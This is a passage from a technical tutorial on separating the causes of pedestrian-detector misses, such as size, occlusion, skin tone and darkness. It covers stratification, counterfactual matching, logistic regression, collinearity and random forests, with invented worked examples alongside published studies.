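| 10 to 20 m | 156 | 55 | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 112 | 41 | 0.925 | 0.469 |
| All distances | 420 | 107 | 0.909 | 0.624 |

The column for distance alone shows whether the bands are narrow enough to remove the effect of distance. A person's distance helps somewhat to predict occlusion over the whole range but not within the two farther bands, so those bands are narrow enough. Distance may still be slightly predictive in the nearest band, but with 10 occluded people the figure is too uncertain to tell. The score remains as good in every band, so distance cannot be the reason it works.

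The researchers then tested the check by deliberately distorting the score. They added a constant 4 m to every estimated depth, which makes the product depend on distance. The AUC over all distances fell only from 0.909 to 0.876, which is still good by most standards, but the lowest AUC within a distance band fell from 0.894 to 0.800. Stratifying by distance can therefore reveal a distortion that an overall figure hides. Results were less favorable in a repeat on 3,293 simulated pedestrians. The score beat distance in all five bands, but its AUC fell from 0.969 for people within 5 m to 0.739 for those beyond 25 m. The depth network used there could not measure well beyond about 8 m.

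The counts in the table also indicate that distance alone does not explain why the detector missed 27% of the heavily occluded people but only 3% of the visible ones. If only distance mattered, everyone in the same distance band would have the same chance of being missed, and the occluded group could do worse only by having a larger share of its members in the bands with high miss rates. About 38% of the heavily occluded people were beyond 20 m, compared with 27% of the visible ones. That is 1.4 times the share, and the ratio is no higher in any other band. The difference in distance could therefore raise a miss rate of 3% to about 4% at most.

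This calculation leaves out 27 people whom all three training runs of the detector missed. Even if all 27 were heavily occluded and more than 20 m away, the limit would rise only to about 6%. Differences in distance within the open-ended last band don't explain the gap either, since the occluded people in it were no farther away than the visible ones. Most of the difference between 3% and 27% must come from the occlusion itself or from something other than distance that accompanies it, such as a cluttered background.

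### When one attribute drowns the others

Programs that search for weak slices compare raw error rates, so they inherit the problem of the invented test set. Gannamaneni and colleagues used a search program called SliceLine, which tries single attributes and then combinations, and ranks each slice by

score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (people outside the slice) / (people in the slice).

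The formula rewards a high error rate and penalises small slices. Applied to the invented test set, where the average error is 20.5%, it gives these results:

| Slice | Share missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short figures | 41.4% | 0.90 |
| Short figures at night | 42% | 0.88 |
| Short figures by day | 40% | 0.54 |
| Everybody at night | 33.25% | 0.52 |

The first three entries in the list are about size, and night is fourth. Night's miss rate is at least one and a half times the average, the usual threshold for a systematic weakness, even though light makes almost no difference to this detector. An engineer working down the list would already know that small people are hard to detect, and would then order night recordings she doesn't need.

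This is one of three reasons Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians before the search. People and programs also have trouble judging the age or clothing of a tiny figure, so the attribute labels would have been poor. And small figures tend to be far away, which leaves the car more time to brake. Removing them is a crude way to hold size fixed, because it keeps one broad stratum and discards the rest. The search then accounted for the remaining differences in size by treating size as an attribute with ten bins.

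The method's findings apply only to the larger figures, and the size cut-off is itself a form of selection that can bias the results. The researchers also limited each slice to two attributes, so a slice of occluded people in dark clothing may still differ from other pedestrians in size and lighting. Skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion still appeared in the weak slices after the researchers removed the small figures, so small figures can't be the only reason for the pattern, but several other explanations remain.

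### Are small people missed because they are blurred?

Small pedestrians are often blurred and badly exposed too, so misses attributed to size may be due to poor image quality. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, using the American dataset of Dollár and colleagues. They studied Checkerboards, one of the best detectors of 2015, which used hand-designed image filters and decision trees instead of a neural network. At a threshold that produced one false positive in every ten images, they sorted its 148 misses and 402 false positives by hand. Small and occluded people made up a large share of the misses.

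The team then measured the size, blur and contrast of each detection. Neither blur nor low contrast was associated with low confidence scores. They concluded that small people are hard to detect because they occupy few pixels, and that detectors would have to make better use of those pixels and their surroundings.

The conclusion is plausible, but the measurement supports it less firmly than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that small people were commonly blurred. If small people also get low scores, blur and low scores should be somewhat correlated even if blur does no harm. The absence of any correlation suggests that blur and size were less closely linked in the measured detections than they looked, or that something masked the link. False detections on trees and traffic lights, which were included in the measurements, may have masked it. The measurements also covered only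 what the detector had found, so they left out people who got no box and therefore had no score.

Comparing blurred and sharp people of the same pixel height would test more directly whether blur causes misses. If the detector missed 50% of both the blurred and the sharp people between 30 and 40 pixels tall, and the two miss rates also matched at other heights, blur would not explain the misses.

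The later work on neural networks partly supports the 2016 result. Both Bayzidi and colleagues and Smajić rejected contrast as a limiting factor but accepted boundary edge strength. They defined contrast as the spread of grey values inside a person's bounding box, so a man in a checked shirt can have high contrast even if his outline disappears into a checked wall behind him. A negative finding applies only to the definition tested, since the same attribute may matter under another.

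### Skin tone, occlusion and the time of day

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) studies skin tone and is a clear early attempt to rule out rival explanations one by one. The researchers sorted people in BDD100K images into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Because the annotators often disagreed about small figures, the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 160 by 63. The images used for testing contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people of that size.

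They tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, detector designs from 2015 and 2017, and reported average precision for two definitions of a match. When a box had to overlap the annotator's box by 0.75, the average was 0.671 for lighter-skinned people and 0.559 for darker-skinned people. At the usual overlap of 0.5, the values were 0.920 and 0.914. Most of the gap therefore concerns how tightly the boxes fit, and it is little evidence of whether the detectors miss darker-skinned people altogether.

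Darker-skinned people might have appeared more often in crowded scenes, where other people partly hid them, so the researchers removed all occluded people and repeated the test. At the stricter overlap, the scores rose to 0.746 and 0.621, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.112 to 0.125. Occlusion makes detection harder for both groups, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

To compare day and night, Wilson and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN they had trained on BDD100K. In daylight, the gap at the stricter overlap was 0.055, close to the 0.063 for all images. At night the gap reversed, with scores of 0.417 for lighter-skinned people and 0.532 for darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. By the bound Wilson and colleagues use, a score measured on n people lies within √(ln 20 / n) of its true value with 95% probability. For 15 people that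 is 0.45, so the 0.115 reversal could easily be due to chance. They estimate that confirming a true gap of 0.05 would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

Lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people were filmed at night in nearly the same proportions. Of those classified as filmed by day or at night, 69 of 366 lighter-skinned people (19%) appeared at night, compared with 15 of 90 darker-skinned people (17%). Time of day therefore can't account for much of the gap in miss rates between the two groups, however badly the detector performs in the dark. This check needs only counts, not miss rates, and is worth making before any adjustment, because a variable with the same distribution in both groups cannot confound the comparison.

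Wilson and colleagues did not test size as an explanation, apart from the minimum size. Adjusting for size can widen a gap in miss rates. If people in the group that a detector handles worse appear larger on average, and are therefore easier to detect, the overall miss rates understate the gap between people of equal size.

### Running out of people

Wilson and colleagues checked occlusion and time of day separately. Checking variables one at a time requires fewer pedestrians than checking them together, but it can mislead. Suppose two groups' miss rates differ by 10 percentage points, half because of size and half because of occlusion, and that size and occlusion are unrelated within each group. Adjusting for either one alone leaves a gap of 5 points. A reader who sees a gap remain after each check may conclude that it has a third cause, even though adjusting for both at once would remove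 it.

The number of strata grows quickly as variables are combined, because the numbers of bins multiply. For BDD100K, Gannamaneni and colleagues used gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour, blur and occlusion, with two values each, and size, with ten. Crossing all of them gives 2⁶ × 10 = 640 strata. If 10,000 people were spread evenly, each stratum would hold about 16. Pedestrians aren't spread evenly, so a few strata would hold hundreds of people and many would hold nobody. By default, SliceLine ignores slices with less than 1% of the data. At most 100 separate strata can each contain 1%, so it would ignore at least 540 of the 640.

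An empty stratum has no miss rate to put into the adjustment formula, and every way of handling this has a drawback. An investigator who drops the stratum should state what share of the people she left out. If she merges it with a neighbouring stratum, for example by combining children and adults, she brings back a difference she meant to remove. If she fits a model to estimate the missing rate from the surrounding strata, she has to trust the model where there are no data.

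Nearly empty strata cause a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose a stratum makes up 5% of the common population but contains only three people filmed at night. Whether the detector misses any one of them changes the adjusted night miss rate by 1.7 points, almost as much as the whole adjusted gap in the invented test set. The result could therefore depend on chance, such as whether one pedestrian stepped in front of a bright shop window.

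Narrow bins reduce distortion but increase noise because each contains fewer people, so the investigator should keep them for the variables that matter most. The first step is to count how each variable is distributed in the two groups. A variable with the same mix in both, like the time of day in the study by Wilson and colleagues, needs no bins for that comparison. Two bins are enough for a variable that differs between the groups but barely affects misses. The narrowest bins should go to a variable such as pixel height, which usually differs between groups and changes the miss rate steeply at the lower end. For continuous variables, the investigator can instead match each person with the most similar one in the other group, so that a figure 49 pixels tall can be compared with one of 50 even if a bin edge would have separated them.

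## Pairing pedestrians that differ in one attribute

Matching people one to one avoids bins. The investigator pairs each person who has the attribute under study with someone who lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible, then averages the differences in detection between partners. Two such people form a counterfactual pair, because the partner stands in for the same pedestrian without the attribute, whom nobody can observe. Matching can't make up for people missing from the data. Where a stratum would have been empty, the nearest partner is a poor match, and an investigator who doesn't check will average that pair in with the rest.

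### How the method finds partners

Gannamaneni and colleagues set out a version of matching for image networks in their 2023 study of counterfactuals. It has six steps:

1. Choose two slices that differ in the attribute under study, and give each person in them a performance score.
2. Subtract one slice's mean score from the other's. This is the plain difference.
3. Rescale every other numerical attribute so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.
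4. For each person in the smaller slice, find the nearest person in the larger one.
5. Discard the pair if the two are more than 0.2 apart.
6. Subtract the scores within each remaining pair and average the results. This is the paired difference.

"Nearest" refers to ordinary straight-line distance, with the rescaled attributes as coordinates:

distance between a and b = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …).

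Suppose the attributes are distance from the car, which ranges from 0 to 100 m in the data, and the share of the body in view. A woman 20 m away with 90% of her body in view has the coordinates (0.20, 0.90). In these coordinates, a man at 26 m with 85% in view is 0.08 away from her, and a man at 21 m with 60% in view is 0.30 away. The first man becomes her partner. If only the second were available, she would drop out of the comparison.

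If the paired difference is close to zero while the plain difference is large, the other recorded attributes account for the gap. If the gap remains after pairing, the attribute under study is a more likely cause, but so is any unrecorded attribute that is correlated with it. The search for pairs starts from the smaller slice, so the result applies to the conditions in which people in that slice appear. One person in the larger slice may be paired with several people in the smaller one.

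### Two weak figures in a simulator

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried the method on 7,394 images of a small town from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The images had 24,424 pedestrian records. They tested DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, so they scored each person by the overlap between the area the network marked and the person's true area.

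The researchers studied one attribute, which of CARLA's ready-made 3D figures the simulator had drawn. They compared the two figures with the lowest mean scores, numbers 9 and 23, with four of the best. They matched pedestrians on five other attributes: distance, the share of the person that is visible, the number of pixels the person fills, the area of the bounding box, and the position of the box's left edge.

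| Strong figure | Lead over figure 9, plain | Lead over figure 9, paired | Lead over figure 23, plain | Lead over figure 23, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The plain differences for the two weak figures, 9 and 23, are only 0.02 apart, so a ranking of slices would have treated them alike. With pairing, figure 9's deficit against figure 26 becomes a lead of 0.027, while figure 23's deficit grows from 0.203 to 0.240. As a sanity check, records were also paired at random, which reproduced the plain differences to within about 0.01.

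They concluded that more training images of figure 9 would help little, but that more of figure 23 might help. Figure 23 has half as many records as figure 26, which is consistent with this. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, since figure 8 has far fewer records than figure 9 and scores much better.

### Checking that the attributes carry information

Pairing pedestrians on attributes unrelated to performance would amount to pairing them at random. The result would be the unadjusted difference in performance, which an investigator could wrongly take as proof that the attribute under study is the cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore checked that pedestrians with similar attributes also had similar scores before comparing any figures.

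They paired every record with its nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, regardless of which figure the neighbour showed, and measured the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs. Scores scattered evenly between 0 and 1 would give 0.41, and random pairs of records gave about 0.35. Matching on a single attribute lowered this by up to 13%, depending on the attribute, and adding more attributes lowered it further, by smaller and smaller amounts.

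The attributes therefore carry some information, but much variation remains, with a standard deviation of 0.30 after the 13% reduction. If the standard deviation were also 0.30 for the pairs in the table, 900 independent pairs would give a mean difference to within about 0.02, and 100 pairs to within 0.06. Gannamaneni and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor a margin of error. The paired deficits of 0.22 to 0.24 for figure 23 would exceed either margin, but the small differences for figure 9 might not, so "no large effect" is a safer reading than "no effect".

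### The records left without a partner

Matching also splits the larger slice into people who were matched and people who were not, which can help find the real weakness. Figure 26 has more records than figure 9. The figure 26 records matched to figure 9 had a mean score of 0.377, and the rest had 0.616. The network does about as badly on figure 26 as on figure 9 when the two appear under similar conditions. The same happened with figures 4 and 24.

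Figure 9 has more records than figure 8, so it was the slice that was split in that comparison. Its records that resembled figure 8's scored 0.509, and the rest scored 0.391. An engineer would next check whether the people in the lower-scoring group are farther away, more hidden or smaller than the others. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest such a search but do not carry it out.

The same averages imply that each partner was used in several pairs. The mean score is about 0.40 in figure 9 and about 0.57 in figure 4. The partners among figure 4's records average 0.41 and the rest 0.60, so only about a fifth of the records can have been partners, yet the two figures have similar numbers of records. A few dozen unusual records could therefore decide the result, and the margins of error above are too narrow because they assume independent pairs.

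### Holding size fixed

Two of the five matched attributes, pixel count and box area, depend partly on the figure, because a small figure fills fewer pixels. They are mediators, so pairing on them estimates something close to a direct effect.

*Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, 2021) reports that CARLA, which generated the images, placed the pedestrians at random on preset pavement positions. A pedestrian's position therefore did not depend on which figure it was. Apart from chance and the later selection of records, the plain difference of 0.183 is an estimate of the total effect of being figure 9 instead of figure 26. Pairing added an estimate of how much of that effect would remain at equal size.

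Six of the 26 figures are children, about half as tall as the adults. The 2021 study also found differences between figures in a separate test that placed every figure at the same spot, and it suggested that physical size, more than age, caused most of the apparent age effect. If figure 9 is one of the small figures, we would expect a paired difference near zero. Its build would still make it harder to see, and a car would still be more likely to overlook part of it. The advice against collecting more images of figure 9 could still be right, because it depends on the direct effect.

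Camera geometry also limits the pairing. CARLA's camera was 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, which gives a focal length of 960 pixels. At 10 m, a 0.9 m child is 86 pixels tall and a 1.8 m adult is 173. An adult would have to stand at 20 m to have a box the same size as the child's, so the search has to compromise between matching distance and matching box size.

The compromise it reaches depends on the scaling. Gannamaneni and colleagues kept records up to a distance of 100 and boxes up to 100,000 pixels. If the data fill those ranges and distances are in metres, a difference of 10 m counts as 0.1, as does a difference of 10,000 pixels in box area. If only these two attributes are counted and boxes are 40% as wide as they are tall, the adult who best matches the child stands at 13 or 14 m and has a box about twice as large. The two are only 0.05 apart, well within the cut-off of 0.2,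 but they differ in both distance and size.

Scaling by the range also lets a few large boxes close to the camera shrink the differences among small figures to almost nothing. An adult at 20 m has a box of about 3,000 pixels and one at 35 m a box of about 1,000. Their scaled areas differ by only 0.02, although the second person is much harder to see. Taking logarithms first would help, because the difference between 40 and 80 pixels would then equal the difference between 200 and 400.

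### Which records went in

The 2021 study divided 10,099 images into 7,394 for training, 1,303 for validation and 1,402 for testing. The pairing experiment used the training images, as the 2023 study states, so the scores describe how well the network handles pictures it has already learned from. The network's weakness on figure 23 probably carries over to new pictures, since a network rarely does better on those. Figure 9's recovery is less certain to carry over, because the network could have learned individual training images of it without learning to recognise the figure in general.

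Repeating this on the test images would settle it. If they have as many pedestrians per image, they would contain about 4,600 records, or fewer than 180 per figure, and good partners would be harder to find.

The records also exclude complete misses, which can remove one half of a matched pair. If the network misses figure 23 entirely at 60 m but finds part of figure 26 there, only figure 26's record stays in the data. The experiment can show which figures the network outlines poorly once it has found them, but not which ones it fails to find.

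Pairing does not control for attributes that nobody recorded. The five recorded attributes did not include crowding or a figure's contrast with the wall behind it. Crowding also affects the score, because the researchers calculated it inside a rectangle cut around each person, and they warned in their 2021 study that the result can be wrong when these rectangles overlap. Even a perfect match would not have isolated one attribute here, because each figure has its own clothes, skin colour and build. Figure 23 was found to be weak, but the cause could be the colour of its clothes or the shape of its body.

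### Judging a match

The experiment used one set of choices, and other fields that rely on matching have studied how such choices fail. A common alternative replaces the list of attributes with a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person has the attribute under study given their other recorded attributes. In a study of night driving, a model might estimate a 70% chance that a pedestrian on a main road was filmed at night and a 10% chance for one in a shopping street. The investigator then pairs people filmed by day with people filmed at night who have the same score. Partners may differ in individual attributes, but over many pairs the two groups should have the same mix of them.

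Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, used propensity scores to test programs that make predictions from tables of personal data, such as whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They separated the people who could be matched from the rest of the test set and measured fairness within each group. In census data, matching men with women kept 19% of the test set. Among these matched people, the share of high earners whom the program correctly identified differed by only 3 percentage points between the sexes. A pedestrian study that matched so few people would need to describe the unmatched ones, since they may be in the most unusual and most dangerous situations.

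A tighter cut-off makes partners more alike but leaves more people without a partner. In a study of schools, *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (2025), a limit on how far partners' propensity scores could differ left 7% to 10% of the schools under study without a partner. Matching on test results that contained measurement error also balanced the groups less well, in most comparisons, than matching on scores corrected for the error. The same problem can arise when a program estimates pedestrian attributes from the image.

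Errors in the attribute under study have a different effect, which one can calculate. In their 2025 work on weak slices, Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a correction for wrong labels, and their formulas imply that

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap,

where p is the share of people labelled as having the attribute who really have it, and q is the share of those labelled as lacking it who really lack it. If both are 90%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 8. The relation assumes that the labelling program's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and their experiments showed that this is not always so.

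After matching, investigators usually check whether the groups have become similar by dividing the difference between the group means for each attribute by the standard deviation. A result under 0.10 counts as good, but this is a weak test. In simulations in *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), matched groups stayed below 0.035 on every attribute, yet the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have because of the remaining differences within pairs.

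That can happen with pixel height. If its standard deviation is 60 pixels, the rule allows the group means to differ by 6 pixels. In the earlier invented test set, the miss rate fell by roughly one point per pixel among figures under 100 pixels, so if the whole difference fell among figures of that size, it would create a gap of about 6 points. Equal means aren't enough either, because a group of people who are all 60 pixels tall has the same mean as a group in which half are 30 and half are 90. It is safer to compare the whole distributions and to repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.05. If the gap keeps moving in one direction as the pairs get closer, poorly matched pairs were producing part of it.

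### Recent detector studies without pairs

Several recent studies have solved the same problem differently. Khoshkdahan and colleagues controlled for size with a single cut at 110 pixels. They had recorded heights for so many pedestrians that they could often have paired people whose heights were within a few pixels of each other.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, examined detectors that find cars in data from laser scanners, which measure distance by bouncing light off objects. Five detectors became more accurate as snow fell more heavily. Filtering the snowflakes out of the data raised average precision by 6.7% on one of the two datasets but left the upward trend intact, so the flakes did not cause it. Yang and Bos traced the trend to the number of laser points on each car, which was higher in heavy snow.

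Whether to pair cars with equal numbers of points depends on why the counts differ. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters the light in more directions, which returns more points. If so, the point count is a mediator, and matching on it would remove part of the snow's effect. If instead the recordings in heavy snow happened to contain nearer cars, the point count is a confounder and belongs among the matched attributes.

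### Pairing misses

The same procedure works when the only outcome is whether the detector finds or misses each pedestrian. Suppose an engineer pairs each of 400 occluded pedestrians with a different visible one at the same distance, with the same pixel height and in the same light.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Detector missed both | 30 |
| Detector missed only the occluded person | 50 |
| Detector missed only the visible person | 20 |
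| Detector found both | 300 |

The detector misses 20% of the occluded people and 12.5% of the visible ones, a gap of 7.5 points. Only the 70 pairs in which it misses one person and finds the other contribute to this gap. If occlusion made no difference, the missed person in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be the occluded or the visible one, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

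Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but an attribute that nobody recorded could still be responsible. The engineer can calculate how strong its effect would have to be. Suppose occluded people also tend to stand in front of more cluttered backgrounds, and the clutter alone doubles the odds that the occluded partner is the one the detector misses. Even if occlusion itself did no harm, the detector would be expected to miss the occluded partner in two thirds of the 70 pairs, and would do so in 50 or more pairs about one time in four. A background effect of that size would be enough to explain the result. If the clutter multiplied the odds by only 1.5, 50 or more would happen about three times in a hundred, and occlusion would remain the better explanation.

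## Regression and other models that predict a miss from attributes

Strata and pairs both depend on finding similar people in the data, who become scarcer as the number of attributes grows. Regression gets around this by assuming a formula for the miss rate. The seven attributes in the BDD100K search produced 640 strata, each needing its own miss rate. A simple regression on the same attributes estimates only 16 numbers: one for each of the six two-valued attributes, nine for the ten size bins, and a constant. It can also predict a miss rate for a stratum that contains nobody. But the prediction depends on how well the formula fits, and a formula that predicts well can still give the wrong answer about which attributes cause misses.

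### Logistic regression

The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome such as a miss is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the detector misses a person, the x's are the person's attributes, and the b's are coefficients fitted to make the observed misses and detections as probable as possible. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of a miss. A miss rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one miss for every four detections. Raising x₁ by one unit while the other attributes in the formula stay the same adds b₁ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b₁, called the odds ratio.

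The invented test set of 10,000 people makes a good exercise because we already know what is in it: most people filmed at night were short in the image, and within each size group the miss rate was 2 points higher at night. The attribute "night" equals 1 for people filmed at night and 0 otherwise, and "short" equals 1 for figures under 100 pixels. Three formulas give these odds ratios:

| Attributes in the formula | Odds ratio for night | Odds ratio for short |
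|---|---|---|
| night | 3.65 | not included |
| night, short | 1.14 | 11.7 |
| night, short, night × short | 1.43 for tall figures, 1.09 for short ones | 12.7 by day, 9.6 at night |

Adding size to the formula removes most of the apparent harm of darkness, as stratifying did. The two-attribute formula assumes that night multiplies the odds by the same number for tall and short figures. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, points out that ordinary regression makes this assumption for every combination of the variables it adjusts for. The product night × short relaxes it. With the product included, the fitted formula is

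log odds of a miss = −2.944 + 0.358 × night + 2.539 × short − 0.275 × night × short.

For a tall figure by day only the constant remains, which corresponds to a miss rate of 5%. For a short figure at night the four numbers add up to −0.322, a miss rate of 42%. The coefficient of the product, −0.275, is the interaction term. With it in the formula, 0.358 is the effect of night for tall figures only, and the effect for short figures is 0.358 − 0.275 = 0.083. People who read down a column of coefficients often overlook this.

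The interaction term differs from zero even though night adds 2 percentage points in both size groups, because the formula measures effects on the log odds, not in percentage points. The term is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to 0.03. It has no real-world cause, because in the four narrower height bins used earlier the odds ratio for night is exactly 1 and the interaction vanishes.

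Entering pixel height as a number avoids bins but assumes a shape for the relationship between height and the log odds of a miss. Across the four bins, the log odds are 0.41, −1.39, −2.20 and −3.18, so they drop steeply at first and then more gently. A single straight-line term for height cannot follow that curve, and because pedestrians at night mostly have small pixel heights, part of the error ends up in the coefficient for night. Statisticians usually fit a smooth curve instead.

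Odds ratios are also easy to misread. By day the detector misses short figures eight times as often as tall ones (40% against 5%), but the odds ratio is 12.7. The two measures agree only when misses are rare. An odds ratio can also change when an investigator adds an attribute that isn't a confounder. Suppose half the people are tall and half are short, both by day and at night. Night raises the miss rate from 10% to 25% for tall figures and from 50% to 75% for short ones, an odds ratio of 3 in both groups. For everyone together, the miss rate rises from 30% to 50%, an odds ratio of only 2.3. Size doesn't confound this comparison, because the mix of sizes is the same by day and at night, but leaving it out still changes the odds ratio.

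It is therefore better to convert a fitted model back into miss rates. The investigator uses the model to predict a miss rate for each of the 10,000 people as if they had been filmed by day, then as if by night, and compares the two averages. The model with the product term gives a difference of 2.0 points, the same as the adjustment formula. The simpler model gives 1.8, which is nearly right on average, although it is wrong about both size groups (0.7 points for tall figures and 3.2 for short ones).

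### Attributes that carry the same information

On one camera, any two of body height, distance and pixel height determine the third, so a regression cannot estimate a separate coefficient for each. In real data the relation is only approximate, because people bend and annotators draw boxes loosely. This near-duplication among attributes is called collinearity. Because the relation is not exact, the software returns a single set of coefficients that looks normal.

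Its usual measure is the variance inflation factor. For attribute j it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in attribute j that the other attributes predict. The standard error of the coefficient grows by about the square root of this factor. Some assumed but realistic spreads show how large it can get. Let distance vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, so that a typical person is up to 1.8 times nearer or farther than the middle one, and let body height vary by 10% and annotators' boxes by 5%.

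| Attributes in the formula | VIF, distance | VIF, pixel height | VIF, body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance, pixel height | 30 | 30 | not included |
| distance, pixel height, body height | 145 | 149 | 5 |

Textbooks usually advise caution when the variance inflation factor is above 5 or 10. A factor of 30 makes a coefficient's standard error about five and a half times as large as it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated, and recovering the lost precision would take 30 times as many people.

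Suppose a detector's misses depend only on pixel height, with a true coefficient of −2 on its logarithm. An engineer who fits the formula to one half of her data might get coefficients of −1.5 for log pixel height and +0.5 for log distance. The other half might give −2.5 and −0.5. From the first fit she would conclude that distance causes misses apart from its effect on size, and from the second that distant people are easier to find than their size suggests. But both fits give the same total effect of distance. Increasing log distance by 1 lowers log pixel height by 1, so the log odds of a miss rise by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 in the first fit and by −0.5 + 2.5 = 2 in the second. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the odds of a miss by four in both fits. The data determine the total effect of distance well but give little information about how much of it acts through size.

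Signs of collinearity include coefficients that change sign when a few records are removed, very wide confidence intervals on attributes that obviously matter, and a model that predicts just as well after the engineer deletes one of those attributes. Deleting an attribute stabilizes the remaining coefficients but changes what they mean. Without pixel height in the model, the coefficient for distance describes the total effect of distance. Without distance, the coefficient for pixel height also includes the effects of everything else that comes with being far away, such as unfamiliar backgrounds and, at night, weak headlight illumination. The engineer should use the causal diagram to choose which attribute to drop, because the variance inflation factor can't determine that.

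*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes a related problem in studies of health and social class. If a regression contains several measures of the same thing, each coefficient reflects only what that measure adds to the others, and none reflects what they share. A pedestrian study that puts box height, box area and distance in one regression has this problem, because all three measure how small somebody looks. Each may get a modest coefficient even if smallness is the main reason for the misses.

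### One formula, one causal question

A regression table lists many attributes side by side, which can lead readers to compare their effects. Epidemiologists call this the Table 2 fallacy, because such lists often appear in the second table of a medical paper. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland with popularising the term in 2013. It explains that a single regression adjusts each attribute for all the others, but a variable that confounds one attribute may be a mediator or a collider for another.

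In the earlier invented example, the detector missed 4% of adults and 13% of children at 35 m, where adults were 100 pixels tall and children were 66. A model that includes both age and pixel height would make age look like a minor factor, with an odds ratio of about 1.3 for children, because it compares them with adults of the same height in the image. The odds ratio for children compared with adults at the same distance is 3.6.

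The stroke primer takes a strict view: only the coefficient of the attribute under study has a causal meaning, and the others aren't worth reporting. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to the family of models that includes logistic regression, likewise concludes that a different attribute generally needs a different model. For the total effects of three common suspects, the diagram of a miss leads to different formulas:

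| Attribute under study | Include in the formula | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | place, hour, light, body height | pixel height, visible share |
| Visible share | distance, body height, place, hour, light | confidence score |
| Darkness | place, distance, body height, visible share | contrast, noise, blur |

The table is based on the assumption that the fleet's schedule, not darkness, determined how far away and how hidden people were. If people keep farther from the kerb after dark, distance mediates the effect of darkness and has to move to the last column.

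### Several frames of one person

Regression software normally treats each row of data as an independent observation, but driving datasets contain many rows per person because a camera records the same pedestrian in frame after frame. In the KITTI test of the occlusion score, Onyenweaku and colleagues had 1,237 detections of fully visible pedestrians, but these came from only 420 people. The 269 detections of heavily occluded pedestrians came from 107 people, and the 26 detections in the nearest distance band came from 10.

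If a detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, so the second frame adds little information. With m frames per person and a correlation r between the outcomes of two frames of the same person, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × r. For three frames and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 2.6 and the standard error is 1.6 times as large. If the invented test set had consisted of three frames each of about 3,300 people, the coefficient for night among tall figures would be 1.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.5, and would no longer pass the usual test of significance.

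Onyenweaku and colleagues dealt with this by resampling pedestrians. They drew people from the dataset at random, allowing repeats, kept all the frames of each person drawn, and recalculated the result. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the confidence interval. Resampling people suits attributes that belong to a person, such as clothing, but a study of rain has to resample recordings, because rain applies to a whole recording.

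### Random forests and Shapley values

A random forest fits curves and interactions automatically, so an engineer with twenty attributes doesn't have to specify them by hand. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. A tree makes its prediction by following a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the box smaller than 400 pixels?"

According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) were the first to use a model that predicts misses from attributes on neural detectors, in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*. They tested three detector designs from 2015 to 2017 (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) on 126,000 labelled road users in nuScenes, all within 50 m of the car, and described each road user with 22 attributes. Pedestrians were one of the seven classes.

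They first grouped the objects by one attribute at a time and measured the difference in recall between the best and worst groups. For RetinaNet, this difference was 88 points for box area in pixels, 41 for occlusion, 37 for distance, 11 for day versus night and 1 for rain. Recall was close to zero for the smallest boxes. Children were roughly 10% less likely to be detected than adults.

To choose attributes for their forest, Ponn and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of the 22 candidates to predict it from the other 21. They removed attributes that were easy to predict, unless removing one lowered the main forest's accuracy by more than 5%. For example, they removed the night attribute because time of day already included it. The main forest, trained on the remaining 15 attributes, predicted correctly in 82.6% of cases whether RetinaNet would find an object. Always predicting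 "found" would have been correct about 63% of the time, if the forest's average output is close to the true detection rate.

The 82.6% may be somewhat too high. Ponn and colleagues describe putting 70% of the images into training and 30% into testing, and images recorded a second apart show many of the same parked cars and pedestrians. Unless all images of a scene were kept in the same set, the forest could recognise objects from its training data.

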